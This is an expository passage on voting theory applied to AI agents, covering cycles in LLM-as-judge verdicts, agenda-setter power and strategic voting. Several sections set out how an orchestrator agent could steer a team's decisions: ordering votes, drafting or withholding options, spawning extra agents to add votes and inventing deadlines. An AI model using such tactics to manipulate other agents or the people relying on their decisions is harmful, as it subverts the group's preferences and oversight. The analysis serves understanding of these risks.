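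Some of these cycles may be due to measurement error. When Gordienko and colleagues randomly redrew the test questions for the HELM cases with a consistent ranking, about 6% of the redrawn samples no longer had one. The original winner still beat every other model in 87%.

### When a single judge contradicts itself

Each metric above ranks the models consistently, but a single AI judge that compares answers two at a time can contradict itself and produce a cycle. Conditions that prevent cycles, such as single-peaked preferences, don't apply here because they assume that each voter has a consistent ranking.

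In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used answers from 20 models to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests. An LLM judge compared each pair of answers twice in each order, and they averaged its verdicts. For four chosen trios of models, they counted the instructions on which the judge's three preferences were inconsistent.

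With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the share of cycles ranged from 4.0%, when at least one model was clearly better or worse than the others, to 8.5%, when all three were closely matched. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was between 21% and 23% for every trio. That is only slightly better than a judge that tossed a coin for each comparison, which would produce a cycle 25% of the time because two of the eight possible combinations of verdicts form one.

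Much of the problem comes from *position bias*, favouring an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of the three verdicts on more than 96% of instructions. But GPT-4-Turbo sometimes produced cycles even when the order made no difference, so there must be other causes. Xu and colleagues suspect that the judge applies different criteria to different pairs when the answers are about equally good. It might prefer one answer because it is more detailed and another because it is clearer, much as the majority in a committee changes from one vote to the next.

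The obvious fixes had mixed results. Showing the answers in both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's inconsistency by between 17% and 44% compared with showing them in a random order. A checklist of criteria helped slightly. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased inconsistency, and allowing it to declare ties increased both.

Averaging over many instructions removes most of the circularity. Xu and colleagues found no cycles when they compared all 20 models by their average results, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. But the rankings depended on the *baseline*, the model against which a leaderboard compares all the others. When they ranked the models 20 times, using each one in turn as the baseline, only 20% of the models kept the same position throughout. On average, two of these rankings agreed on 61% of positions. Whoever chooses the baseline therefore has some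 influence over the ranking even when there is no cycle.

Averaging does not help a system that must pick one answer to one question. If the system keeps the winner of each comparison and compares it with the next answer, it is using the amendment procedure with a single voter. An orchestrator that knows the judge's preferences form a cycle could then decide the result by choosing the order of the comparisons, even with no disagreement among evaluators.

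*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, 67.96% "non-transitivity" with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max as the judge. This is the share of answers that belong to an inconsistent group, so it isn't comparable with the rates above, which are shares of trios that form a cycle. The paper also treats a verdict as a tie if it changes when the answers swap places. If A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C, all three answers count as inconsistent, although there is no cycle of wins. When a question has many answers, a few such ties can connect most of the answers into one inconsistent group. The figure shows that the judge often fails to produce a clear ranking, but it doesn't show that two thirds of its choices are circular.

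Yu and colleagues also trained a smaller judge on Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts, once using all of them and once using the roughly 80% that remained after removing those that conflicted with a consistent ranking. Filtering the verdicts reduced inconsistency on the same measure from 64.28% to 50.50% and raised agreement with human evaluators by 0.6%.

All of these judges are now old, so their exact rates shouldn't be applied to current models. GPT-4-Turbo's advantage over GPT-3.5-Turbo suggests that better judges contradict themselves less. But GPT-4-Turbo's rate roughly doubled when the answers came from closely matched models, so a better judge may still contradict itself when comparing several good answers.

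### Is constant turnover a cycle?

None of these counts comes from a deployed group of agents making decisions together, so they don't measure how often such groups cycle. Simulations come somewhat closer. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), language-model agents play workers who decide how much to work, while another agent acts as planner and sets their taxes. In the democratic version, the workers vote at the end of each tax year whether to keep the planner or replace it with a challenger. The candidates publish their tax plans before the vote.

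In a run with 100 workers, the leader changed almost every year. Each new leader reset the tax schedule, and the workers' overall welfare rose and fell with the quality of the schedule. A cycle could produce this pattern, and Plott's result gives a reason to expect one when several tax rates are set at once.

But turnover alone doesn't show a cycle. If each challenger offers a plan that most workers prefer to all the earlier ones, the leader changes every year even though the majority's preferences are consistent. The workers might also tend to vote against whoever is in office, or vote somewhat at random. A cycle would require an earlier plan to beat a later one that had replaced it through a series of majority votes, and Karten and colleagues don't report such votes. Even if an old plan returned, the workers might only have changed their minds, since their incomes and experiences change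 from year to year.

A smaller run with three workers is closer to evidence against cycling. When three agents divide a fixed sum by majority vote, every division loses to some other, because the agent with the worst deal can always offer one of the others a better one. Taxes affect how much people work, so the sum is not quite fixed, but the incentive to make such offers is similar. Yet the same two workers kept electing each other, with the leader changing repeatedly, and the third worker's utility stayed about 25% below theirs.

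Researchers could test for cycles in such a simulation by stopping it, collecting the plans from past elections and asking the same workers to vote on every pair. Twenty plans would need 190 votes. Researchers would have to keep the workers' circumstances fixed throughout and repeat each vote with the order of the plans reversed, since the agents may have the same position bias as the judges.

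## How much can an agenda setter achieve when agents vote as they prefer?

Even a setter who knows every agent's ranking can't always get the result it wants, because the majority relation and the voting procedure limit which options can win. To find those limits, suppose that every vote is sincere. Three agents must choose one of four plans, and they rank the plans as follows:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
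|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | A | B | C | D |
| Agent 2 | D | A | B | C |
| Agent 3 | C | D | A | B |

All three agents prefer A to B. Majorities of two to one prefer B to C, C to D and D to A, so the four plans form a cycle. In the two remaining comparisons, A beats C and D beats B.

If the plans come up in the order A, B, C, D, the two main procedures produce different winners. Under the amendment procedure, A defeats B and C but then loses to D. Under the successive procedure, A fails because only agent 1 prefers it to every plan still to come. B fails for the same reason, and C then wins because a majority prefers it to D.

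There are 24 possible orders, and each plan wins on some of them:

| Plan | Orders on which it wins, amendment | Orders on which it wins, successive |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 8 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 4 |
| D | 10 | 10 |

An order picked at random would lead to B one time in twelve. But a setter who wants B can choose one of the two orders that lead to it, even though every agent prefers A to B.

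### Building a winning agenda

Miller (1977), in *Graph-Theoretical Approaches to the Theory of Voting*, showed that if no two options tie, a setter using the amendment procedure can get any member of the top cycle adopted, but no other option.

The winner always comes from the top cycle, because each of its members beats every option outside it. Once a member enters the voting, only another member can defeat it.

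The setter can make any member of the top cycle win. When there are no ties, the top cycle can always be arranged in a loop in which each option beats the next. The setter puts any options from outside the top cycle first on the agenda, then follows the loop backwards, ending with its favourite. In the example, the loop runs from A to B to C to D and back to A. A setter who wants B therefore uses the order A, D, C, B. D defeats A, C defeats D, and B defeats C.

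If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member of the top cycle, so the order makes no difference. Leaving ties aside, the order could have mattered for only 24% of the OpenML datasets in the previous section and 16% of the HELM cases. Where it could have mattered, though, the setter would have had at least three options to choose from.

The backwards loop also works under the successive procedure. Each option on the list comes just before one that beats it, so no majority can prefer it to everything still to come, and the vote passes down the list to the setter's favourite. Any option a setter can get adopted under the amendment procedure can therefore also win under the successive procedure, as Yang (2025) notes in *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners*. Some options can win only under the successive procedure.

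### Why the successive procedure is easier to steer

Yang gives an example in which three voters rank four options in a way that produces a Condorcet winner, here called W:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | W | X | Y | Z |
| Agent 2 | Z | W | X | Y |
| Agent 3 | X | Y | W | Z |

W beats each of the other three options by two votes to one, so it wins on every agenda under the amendment procedure. But under the successive procedure, W fails if it is voted on first, because only agent 1 prefers it to all three others. X comes next and wins with the votes of agents 1 and 3.

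A setter can produce a worse outcome than that, even when the group has a Condorcet winner, as it does here. On the order X, W, Z, Y, only agent 3 votes for X and only agent 1 votes for W, so both are rejected. Y then beats Z, and the group adopts Y even though every agent prefers X. The setter can get any option adopted except Z, which loses to each of the others.

This is because W beats its rivals with different majorities. Agents 1 and 2 prefer it to X and Y, while agents 1 and 3 prefer it to Z. Under the amendment procedure, W faces its rivals one at a time, so different majorities can support it in different votes. Under the successive procedure, it needs a single majority that prefers it to all the remaining options.

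Bredereck and colleagues point out that a Condorcet winner is certain to win a successive vote only if it is in one of the last two positions. In either position, every option before it fails because a majority prefers the Condorcet winner. If it is second to last, it then faces only the last option, which it beats.

Bredereck and colleagues also give a method for finding a successive agenda on which a chosen option wins. The setter puts that option last and builds the agenda backwards. Until the list is complete, it keeps adding to the front any option that no single majority prefers to everything already on the list. If at some point every remaining option has such a majority, no successive agenda will work.

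Much of the theory of agenda power covers only the amendment procedure. In *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, Ordeshook and Schwartz (1987) point out that committees and legislatures, including the US Congress, often use other kinds of agendas, and that agendas have more influence over the result once the theory includes these.

### From the centre to somewhere nobody wants

The setter has much more power than with a fixed list if it can propose any point in a space with two or more dimensions, such as every combination of speed, cost and safety in a software release. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that if voters prefer options closer to their ideals and every point loses a majority vote to some other point, then a chain of majority votes leads from any point to any other. In 1978 Norman Schofield proved a version for a wider class of smooth preferences.

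McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, showed that weaker assumptions are generally enough to connect almost any two points. The assumptions are that each voter's liking for an option changes continuously as the option changes, and that no two voters have identical preferences over even a small region. As in Miller's result for a list of options, the setter can reach anything in the top cycle, which in McKelvey's continuous space includes almost every option.

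A short path shows how this works. Return to the speed, cost and safety agents and their triangle of ideal release plans, and start from the plan at its centre. The setter proposes plans P, Q and R in turn:

| Plan | Distance from speed agent's ideal | Distance from cost agent's ideal | Distance from safety agent's ideal | Who prefers it to the plan before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 | |
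| P | 1.68 | 1.68 | 3.36 | Speed and cost |
| Q | 4.41 | 1.58 | 3.32 | Cost and safety |
| R | 4.34 | 5.98 | 3.22 | Speed and safety |

The setter finds each new plan by reflecting the current one across the line through two agents' ideals, then moving it 0.1 units back towards the line. The reflection leaves those two agents exactly as well off as before, and the small move makes both slightly better off. The third agent is usually much worse off, but the other two outvote it.

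After three votes, the group has adopted a plan much further from every agent's ideal than the one it started with. All three agents would prefer to return to the centre, but the setter has ended the agenda. McKelvey notes that agendas can generally reach even options like R, when another option is better for everyone.

Teams of AI agents may not meet McKelvey's 1979 assumptions, because copies of one model with the same instructions could have identical preferences. An agenda setter may still be able to steer them. In the earlier example of 300 agents in three equal camps, the same three proposals would lead the group from the centre to R.

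The theorem establishes only that a path exists. To use one, the setter must know the agents' preferences, be free to propose any point, and have time for all the votes the path requires. The agents must also keep voting sincerely even as the outcomes get worse for them.

Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, show that moving a group towards the centre is much easier than moving it away. They measure the difficulty with the *yolk*, the smallest circle that meets every line with at most half of the voters' ideals on each side. A proposal can defeat the current option only if it is less than one yolk diameter further from the yolk's centre than the current option is. In the triangle, the yolk is the circle that just fits inside, with a diameter of 1.73 units. R is 4.3 units from the centre, so any path to it needed at least three votes.

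The yolk usually shrinks as a group grows, if the members' ideals are spread fairly evenly around a centre. A setter then needs many more rounds of voting to move the group far from the centre, and has a narrower range of proposals to choose from in each round. If the members form three separate camps, adding agents to each camp doesn't shrink the yolk, so it doesn't make the setter's task harder.

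### Deciding what gets on the list

A setter who can't choose the order of votes may still be able to choose the options. In the earlier example with plans A, B, C and D, if D is left off the list, agents 1 and 2 rank A first, so A wins in every order under both procedures. Adding D, which beats A, completes the cycle. The setter can then get B adopted with the order A, D, C, B, because D eliminates A, the only plan that B could not have beaten in the final vote.

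Withholding an option can be just as effective. If all four plans are available, a setter that wants A can leave out D, and one that wants D can leave out C, the only plan that beats D. The voting record would not show that a missing option would have changed the result.

Group members may also keep issues off the agenda themselves. In *A Shut Mouth Catches No Flies*, Barberà and Gerber (2017) study groups that first decide which issues to raise and then vote on each one. They find that under two prominent voting procedures, a stable agenda may leave out almost any set of issues. Which issues it leaves out depends in subtle ways on the members' preferences.

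When people vote, adding or removing options takes effort. Yang mentions the work of recruiting extra candidates for an election and the negotiations or legal action that may be needed to remove one. A language model, by contrast, can draft a hundred alternative plans in minutes, and an orchestrator that can query the other agents can also test which drafts would win.

In the triangle example, this might take few drafts. About 21% of the points inside the triangle would beat the centre, the natural compromise, in a majority vote. If an agent drafted ten plans at random from inside the triangle, there would be a 90% chance that at least one beat the centre. A setter with a particular goal needs more than one lucky draft, but it can keep every draft that moves the group towards that goal and discard the rest.

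Yang analyses how hard it is for an agenda setter to work out which options or voters to add or delete to make a particular option win or stop it from winning. The setter can add or delete only a limited number and can't change the order in which options come up.

| | Adding or deleting options | Adding or deleting voters |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment procedure | Easy | Hard |
| Successive procedure | Hard | Hard to make an option win, easy to stop one |

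"Easy" means that a known method always finds the answer in a time that grows moderately with the size of the problem. "Hard" means NP-hard, so no such method exists unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. So the amendment procedure is easier to exploit for a setter who controls the list, even though it gives less power to one who controls the order.

Computational hardness gives a small group little protection against agenda control, because it describes how the work grows in the worst cases as problems get larger. A setter choosing which of 15 optional proposals to include has only 32,768 possible lists to check, which takes a computer very little time. Yang also notes that many voting problems that are hard in theory have turned out to be easy to solve on practical examples.

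One protection doesn't depend on computing power. Under the amendment procedure, an option that opens the agenda must beat every other option in turn, so it wins only if it is the Condorcet winner. Adding rivals therefore can't make a losing first option win, although deleting rivals can.

### How often could a setter have changed a real result?

Bredereck and colleagues proved that a setter who controls only the order can easily compute a winning agenda, or show that none exists, under both procedures. With n voters and m options, the work grows in proportion to n × m² for the successive procedure and n × m² + m³ for the amendment procedure. For ten agents and a thousand options, that is roughly ten million simple steps for the first and one billion for the second, either of which an ordinary computer can finish in seconds.

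An agenda setter needs the agents' complete rankings to work out which options it can make win. If it knows only parts of them, checking whether an option could win is computationally hard under both the successive and amendment procedures. Checking whether an option is certain to win is easy under the successive procedure but hard under the amendment procedure. An orchestrator that collects full rankings before it fixes the agenda has the information it needs.

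Bredereck and colleagues then asked how often real rankings would have given a setter any choice. They used PrefLib, a public library of preference data, and took all 135 sets of ballots that had complete rankings and an odd number of voters. Of these, 56 had three options, 52 had four, one had seven, and 26 had between 14 and 242. The number of voters ranged from 5 to 14,081 across the library's complete rankings. For each set, they calculated what share of the other options could have replaced the original winner on some agenda. The averages were as follows:

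| | Three or four options | Five or more options |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment procedure | 0% | 3.5% |
| Successive procedure | 15.7% | 8.1% |

In a 2017 extended version of the study, which added one more set of ballots, Bredereck and colleagues reported averages of 3.4% and 9.9% for the longer lists.

All 108 sets with three or four options had a Condorcet winner, so no order of votes could have changed the outcome under the amendment procedure. Under the successive procedure, about one in six of the losing options could have won on the same ballots. Bredereck and colleagues conclude that successful agenda control is very rare, but their conclusion fits the amendment procedure better than the successive one. They also suggest that parliaments using the successive procedure should switch to the amendment procedure.

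The 3.5% for longer lists is harder to interpret because it is an average over only 27 sets of ballots, and a single set in which nearly every option could win would be enough to produce it. The average share of winnable options was small, but we can't tell from it how often a setter would have had some choice.

These results don't contradict the McKelvey–Schofield theorem, which assumes a setter who can propose anything, because the setter in the study could only reorder a fixed list. In practice, a setter under the amendment procedure is more dangerous with the power to write new options than with control of the order alone. None of the ballots came from parliaments or AI agents, and some came from groups of thousands of voters, so small teams of agents may give a setter more opportunities.

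Bredereck and colleagues also measured how many extra voters would be needed to make a given option win if they all submitted the rankings that best helped it. On lists of up to eight options, the average was 40% of the original electorate under the amendment procedure and 46% under the successive procedure. On longer lists, it was over 90% under both. Persuading that many more people to vote would be hard, but 40% of a five-agent team is only two agents. An orchestrator that can start new agents and write their instructions could easily add two votes.

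### Setting the agenda before seeing the votes

A setter may not need to know how each agent will vote if it knows roughly what rankings to expect. *Strategic Partitioning and Manipulability in Two-Round Elections* (De Santis, Di Crescenzo and Mustaro, 2026) studies a setter who must divide the options into two groups before seeing any votes. Each voter then picks its favourite in each group, and the option with the most votes in each group goes to a final.

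The voters' rankings come at random from a pool that the setter has filled with rotated rankings, like those in Sauermann's worst case. With 30 options in a circle, one ranking runs from 1 to 30, another runs from 2 to 30 and then 1, and so on.

Suppose the setter wants option 1 to win. It puts options 1 to 9 and the odd numbers from 11 to 21 in one group, and the remaining options in the other. Voters whose rankings start with any option from 22 to 30 rank option 1 above the rest of its group, so they vote for it. Option 1 can therefore expect a third of the first-round votes, while no rival in its group can expect more than about 7%.

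The division also leaves option 1 with a weak opponent. By the same logic, option 10 will probably win the other group, and about 70% of voters prefer option 1 to option 10. In simulations with 51 voters, a setter using this method succeeded 99% of the time. In about 92% of simulated electorates, the setter could have made any of the 30 options win by rotating the groups around the circle.

More options make this easier, because the favourite's rivals split the remaining votes more ways. More voters also help the setter, because a larger sample is more likely to resemble the pool. With very many options, each additional voter cuts the chance of failure by about a fifth.

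De Santis and colleagues present their cyclic pool as an extreme case rather than a model of real voters. It is more plausible for AI agents, because a developer could produce something close to it by assigning them conflicting roles.

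## Does strategic voting protect the group from the agenda setter?

The previous section's agendas work because the agents vote sincerely. To see what changes when they vote strategically, suppose that accuracy, speed and brevity, the three metrics of the opening example, are now the goals of three agents:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy agent | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
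| Speed agent | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Brevity agent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

A setter who favours GPT-3.5 uses the amendment procedure, putting GPT-4 against Qwen1.5 first and then the winner against GPT-3.5. Strategic agents reason backwards from the last vote, a method known as *backward induction*. Everyone votes sincerely in the last vote because nothing follows it, so GPT-3.5 would beat GPT-4 but lose to Qwen1.5. The first vote therefore decides whether GPT-3.5 or Qwen1.5 wins overall. The accuracy and speed agents prefer Qwen1.5, so they vote for it in the first vote, and it goes on to win.

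Only the accuracy agent changes its vote. It stops voting for GPT-4, which would have lost anyway, and gets its second choice instead of its last.

But a setter who expects this can simply choose another agenda:

| First vote | Held back | Sincere agents adopt | Strategic agents adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 against Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | Qwen1.5 |
| Qwen1.5 against GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
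| GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-4 |

In a cycle of three, sincere agents adopt the option held back, and strategic agents adopt the option that beats it. The setter can still get any of the three adopted if it knows how the agents vote. It doesn't need to know this about every agent. Holding back GPT-3.5 gets GPT-3.5 adopted if the accuracy agent is sincere, and holding back GPT-4 does so if the speed agent is strategic. The setter can therefore get GPT-3.5 adopted unless the accuracy agent is strategic and the speed agent is sincere.

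### What strategic voting rules out

With four or more options, strategic voting can reduce the number of outcomes the setter can bring about. In the previous section's example with four plans, agent 1 ranks them A-B-C-D, agent 2 ranks them D-A-B-C, and agent 3 ranks them C-D-A-B. Under the amendment procedure, a setter could lead sincere agents to choose B, although all three prefer A to B, but no order of votes leads strategic agents to choose B.

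Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast found a quick way to solve such agendas. Their method works backwards from the option that enters last, which is always kept, and keeps each earlier option that beats everything kept so far. The last option kept wins. If the order is D, A, B, C, for example, we keep C, then B, which beats C, then A, which beats both. We drop D because it loses to C, so A wins.

In this example, the plan that enters last settles the result:

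| Enters last | Strategic agents adopt |
|---|---|
| A or B | D |
| C | A |
| D | C |

If the group always votes on its default last, as many parliaments do, the setter has no influence here at all.

B can never win because A *covers* it, meaning that A beats B and every plan that B beats. The only plan B beats is C, and A beats C too. To win, B would have to beat every other plan we kept. But A would also beat all of those plans, as well as B, so we would have kept A too. B would then have to beat A, which it doesn't.

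The *uncovered set* consists of the options that no other option covers, which here are A, C and D. Nicholas Miller introduced it in 1980 and showed that strategic voting under the amendment procedure always leads to one of its members. *The Uncovered Set in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and colleagues, 1987) gives a convenient test: an uncovered option beats every other option directly or through one intermediary. For instance, C loses to A, but it beats D, which beats A. An option that everyone ranks below some other option is always covered, so strategic agents at least avoid choosing such an option under this procedure.

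Being uncovered doesn't guarantee that an option can win. Banks (1985), in *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control*, identified exactly which options a setter can get strategic voters to choose, now called the *Banks set*. An option is in this set if it is at the top of a chain in which each option beats all those below it, and no other option beats every member of the chain. The setter can make the top option win by placing the chain at the end of the agenda, with its bottom member last.

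The Banks set and the uncovered set are the same in the four-plan example, but they can differ when there are more options. Banks gives a nine-option example in which an uncovered option can't win on any agenda. That option beats three others that form a cycle, so a chain can include at most two of them. Whichever two the setter includes, some other option beats the whole chain. If a single majority within the cycle were reversed, the option could win, but the uncovered set would stay the same.

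Banks also proved that whenever there is no Condorcet winner, at least three options can win. So when a group's top options form a cycle, a setter who is free to arrange the whole agenda always has some choice over the outcome, even if everyone votes strategically.

The Banks set matters even when nobody controls the agenda. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001), in *Equilibrium Agenda Formation*, find that it also describes the results when the agenda forms in equilibrium under the amendment procedure. Miller, Grofman and Feld extend the Banks set to sincere voters, for whom "memory" can replace "foresight". Suppose a group keeps a record of its provisional choices, which software can do easily, and accepts a new proposal only if it beats all of them. The group then can't cycle, and if it continues until no proposal qualifies, it ends in the Banks set.

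### The older view and its limits

These results led many theorists to believe that strategic voters could limit an agenda setter's power. *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (1981), an early version of Shepsle and Weingast's work, concludes that how a group constructs its agenda constrains what majorities can choose.

The limits on the setter are clearest when options are points in a space. A setter can lead sincere voters almost anywhere, but strategic voting restricts the outcome to uncovered points. Feld and colleagues show that in two dimensions these points all lie within 3.7 yolk radii of the yolk's centre. This protects large groups with evenly spread ideal points, because their yolks are usually small.

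Strategic voting protects small teams with conflicting roles much less. For three voters whose ideals form an equilateral triangle, like the speed, cost and safety agents, the uncovered set and the Banks set are both the whole triangle. Strategic voting would stop the setter from taking the group to plan R, which is far outside the triangle, but the setter could still move the group from the centre to a plan that suits one agent almost perfectly.

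The older view also depends on the amendment procedure. According to *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, other common procedures give the setter more influence, even over strategic voters. Suppose strategic agents use the successive procedure, and the four plans come up in the order B, C, D, A. If B, C and D all failed, the group would adopt A, but a majority prefers D to A, so D would pass if the group reached it. Knowing this, a majority would pass C, which it prefers to D. The first vote is therefore in effect between B and C. Agents 1 and 2 vote for B, so the group adopts it, although every agent prefers A to B.

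If a list has no ties, strategic agents voting under the successive procedure reach the same result as sincere agents voting under the amendment procedure with the list reversed. Strategic agents can therefore end up with any member of the top cycle, covered or not. In a cycle of three options, the first option on the list always wins.

### A setter who proposes in real time

If the setter fixes the whole agenda in advance, strategic agents can work out where each vote will lead. But an orchestrator can instead wait for each result before choosing the next proposal. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) show in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* that a setter who does this can often get its favourite option, however far ahead the voters look.

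In their model, the group starts with a default option and votes over a known number of rounds. In each round the setter, who has no vote, proposes an option, and the group chooses between it and the option currently in place. Whatever is in place after the last round is final. The setter can't commit in advance to later proposals.

One of their examples has the same rankings as our four plans. The default is A, and the setter prefers B, then C, then D, then A. If the setter must fix the agenda in advance, the best it can get from strategic agents is C, by listing C and then D. If it has three rounds and can choose each proposal as it goes, it gets B.

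To see why, start with the last round. The setter will propose whatever it likes best among the plans that would beat the one in place. If A is in place, only D can beat it, so the result is D. If D is in place, the result is C, and if C is in place, the result is B. Working backwards from there gives the final result for each number of rounds remaining:

| Plan in place | One round left | Two rounds left | Three rounds left |
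|---|---|---|---|
| A | D | C | B |
| D | C | B | B |
| C | B | B | B |
| B | B | B | B |

In the first round, the setter proposes D. The group will end up with B if it accepts and C if it refuses. Agents 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so they vote to accept. They then vote for C in the second round and B in the third.

All three agents prefer A to B and foresee that B will win, but voting no doesn't keep A. If A were still in place in the last round, the setter would propose D, and agents 2 and 3 would vote for it. The setter could even propose B at the start. Agents 1 and 2 would accept it, even though everyone prefers the default, because refusing would lead to C.

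A binding agreement to reject every proposal would protect the agents from the agenda setter. Each agent would gain from it, but agents 2 and 3 would want to break it at the last vote. Ali and colleagues assume that nobody can make such commitments. Agents running on shared software might be able to, if their developer lets them lock in their future votes.

The same three proposals also work on sincere agents, since D beats A, C beats D, and B beats C. So a setter that can respond to each result doesn't need to know whether the agents are all sincere or all strategic, though it would need to know this with a fixed agenda.

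A team can be harder to steer when only some of its agents look ahead. Suppose only agent 3 does, and it knows that the others don't. It votes against C, its own favourite, until the last round, and then votes for it. The setter has no round left in which to replace C with B, so the group ends up with C. Adding rounds doesn't help the setter, because agent 3 can still wait until the last one.

### When the setter gets everything it wants

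Ali and colleagues call a decision *manipulable* if, for every option except the setter's favourite, there is another option that both the setter and a majority prefer. They prove that when the list of options is finite and nobody's ranking has ties, a setter with enough rounds gets its favourite in every equilibrium, from every default, if and only if the decision is manipulable. In an equilibrium, no participant could do better at any point by acting differently, given what the others will do. One round fewer than the number of options is always enough.

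The general proof repeats the steps of the example. Each extra round lets the setter improve on the result it would get with one fewer round, as long as a majority also prefers the improvement. Manipulability ensures that such an improvement exists until the setter reaches its favourite outcome.

The condition depends on the setter's whole ranking as well as the group's, because a threat works only if the setter would carry it out. Suppose the setter's favourite is A, D is in place, and only C beats D. A setter who prefers C to D can reach A in two rounds. If the agents refuse A in the first round, the setter will propose C in the second and win, so the majority that prefers A to C accepts A. But a setter who likes C less than D would never propose C in the last round. The agents know this, so they can safely refuse anything else and keep D.

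For these three agents, the decision is manipulable under 10 of the 24 rankings a setter could have. So with a short fixed list, total control is possible but far from guaranteed. If there is a Condorcet winner, the decision is manipulable only when that option is already the setter's favourite.

When options are points in a space, manipulability depends on the number of issues. Ali and colleagues prove that with three or more dimensions, if everyone prefers options closer to their ideal, almost every arrangement of ideals is manipulable, even when the voters largely agree and the setter wants something far away. With two dimensions, manipulability fails whenever the setter's ideal lies outside the area spanned by the voters' ideals, as plan R does in the triangle example. A setter in that position can gain by adding a third issue, even one on which it already has what it wants.

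The setter is also very strong when it can redistribute money, or perhaps computing time, among the participants, because it can always take something from one voter and use it to win over the others. It needs at most as many rounds as the Nakamura number, which is three for three agents deciding by simple majority and five for five agents with a quota of four. A higher quota therefore slows this setter down but doesn't stop it, unless the group requires unanimity.

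These results require a fixed deadline. Ali and colleagues point to earlier models in which negotiations could continue indefinitely, and the possibility of reconsidering greatly weakened the setter. The setter also does worse with only one round than with several. A setter may therefore benefit from inventing a deadline. Developers commonly limit how many rounds a group of agents gets to save money, and under this theory that limit could strengthen whoever chooses the proposals.

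The model also assumes that everyone knows everyone else's preferences, that the agents reason correctly all the way to the end, that each agent votes as if its vote were decisive, and that only the setter may make proposals. A setter dealing with AI agents may know their rankings, but the agents often won't know each other's.

### A second route to influence

A Condorcet winner protects a group from a setter who reorders amendment votes, but Anesi and Yu (2025) argue in *No Way Out* that having one leaves the group more exposed to another kind of influence. They consider a committee that chooses policies repeatedly and learns about each one by trying it.

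Suppose that, left alone, a committee would choose policy 2 in the first period and policy 1 in the next two. A lobby that wants policy 1 chosen as often as possible can force it through in the first period. In general, the lobby might then get its policy once instead of twice, because the committee would learn about policy 1 instead of policy 2 and might choose other policies in both remaining periods.

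That can't happen if there is a Condorcet winner at every stage, whatever the committee learns. Policy 2 was the Condorcet winner at first, so it still beats every untried alternative after the forced trial of policy 1, which means the second choice must be policy 1 or policy 2. If it is policy 2, the committee has tried the same two policies as it would have without the lobby, and it chooses policy 1 in the third period. Either way, the lobby gets its policy at least twice.

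Anesi and Yu prove this for any number of periods and many ways of learning. The main restriction is that trying one policy mustn't change how members compare two others. They show that forcing an early trial can't reduce the number of times the group chooses the lobby's option, but not that lobbying will succeed or that groups with cycles are safe from it. If AI agents repeatedly choose among tools, a vendor that gets its tool selected once could benefit in this way, unless trials also teach the agents something about rival tools.

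### Do AI agents vote strategically?

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to voting rules that always pick a single winner without using chance and that allow any of three or more options to win. Under every such rule, either one voter dictates the result or some voter can sometimes gain by voting strategically, that is, by misreporting its preferences.

Whether language-model agents find and use these opportunities is still largely unknown. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for measuring this but reports no results for language models. The benchmark contains 600 elections, each with five voters and three to five options. The model is one of the voters and is given its own true ranking, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-break. A program checks every ballot the model could cast to find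 which would improve the result for the model.

The elections use five rules. *Plurality* counts first choices, and *approval voting* counts how many voters accept each option. *Borda* gives points for each place in a ranking. *Instant runoff* repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, and *Copeland* counts wins in two-way comparisons. The plan is to test four unnamed model configurations with four prompts, giving 9,600 responses. One prompt asks for a sincere vote, and another asks for the best achievable result.

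Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues selected the elections so that a voter can gain by misreporting its preferences in exactly half of them. That share doesn't show how often such chances arise naturally. In the elections where a gain is possible, a voter that picks a valid ballot at random would achieve one 22% of the time, with rates from 13% under Borda to 30% under instant runoff. A model would have to do clearly better than this to show strategic skill. Even then, the benchmark wouldn't test backward induction, because each voter casts only one ballot and there is no agenda to solve.

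Other AI systems can learn to vote strategically. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) trained over 100,000 small neural networks to cast ballots that would get them a better result than sincere voting. The networks voted in groups of 5 to 21 and had only partial information about the other votes. They learned to exploit Borda easily but had much more trouble with instant runoff, although a voter with full information can often manipulate it. Minimax and Split Cycle, two rules that always choose a Condorcet winner where one exists, were the most resistant to manipulation overall. Because these networks did nothing but vote, the experiment is better evidence about the rules than about what a language model would do unprompted. Still, it suggests that training agents to get good results from votes could make them strategic.

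Studies outside voting suggest that language models often report their preferences honestly even when they might gain by lying. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, had agents submit rankings to systems that match applicants with employers or schools. The agents told the truth substantially more often than people do in similar experiments, both under deferred acceptance, where an applicant can never gain by lying, and under a modified version where lying sometimes pays off.

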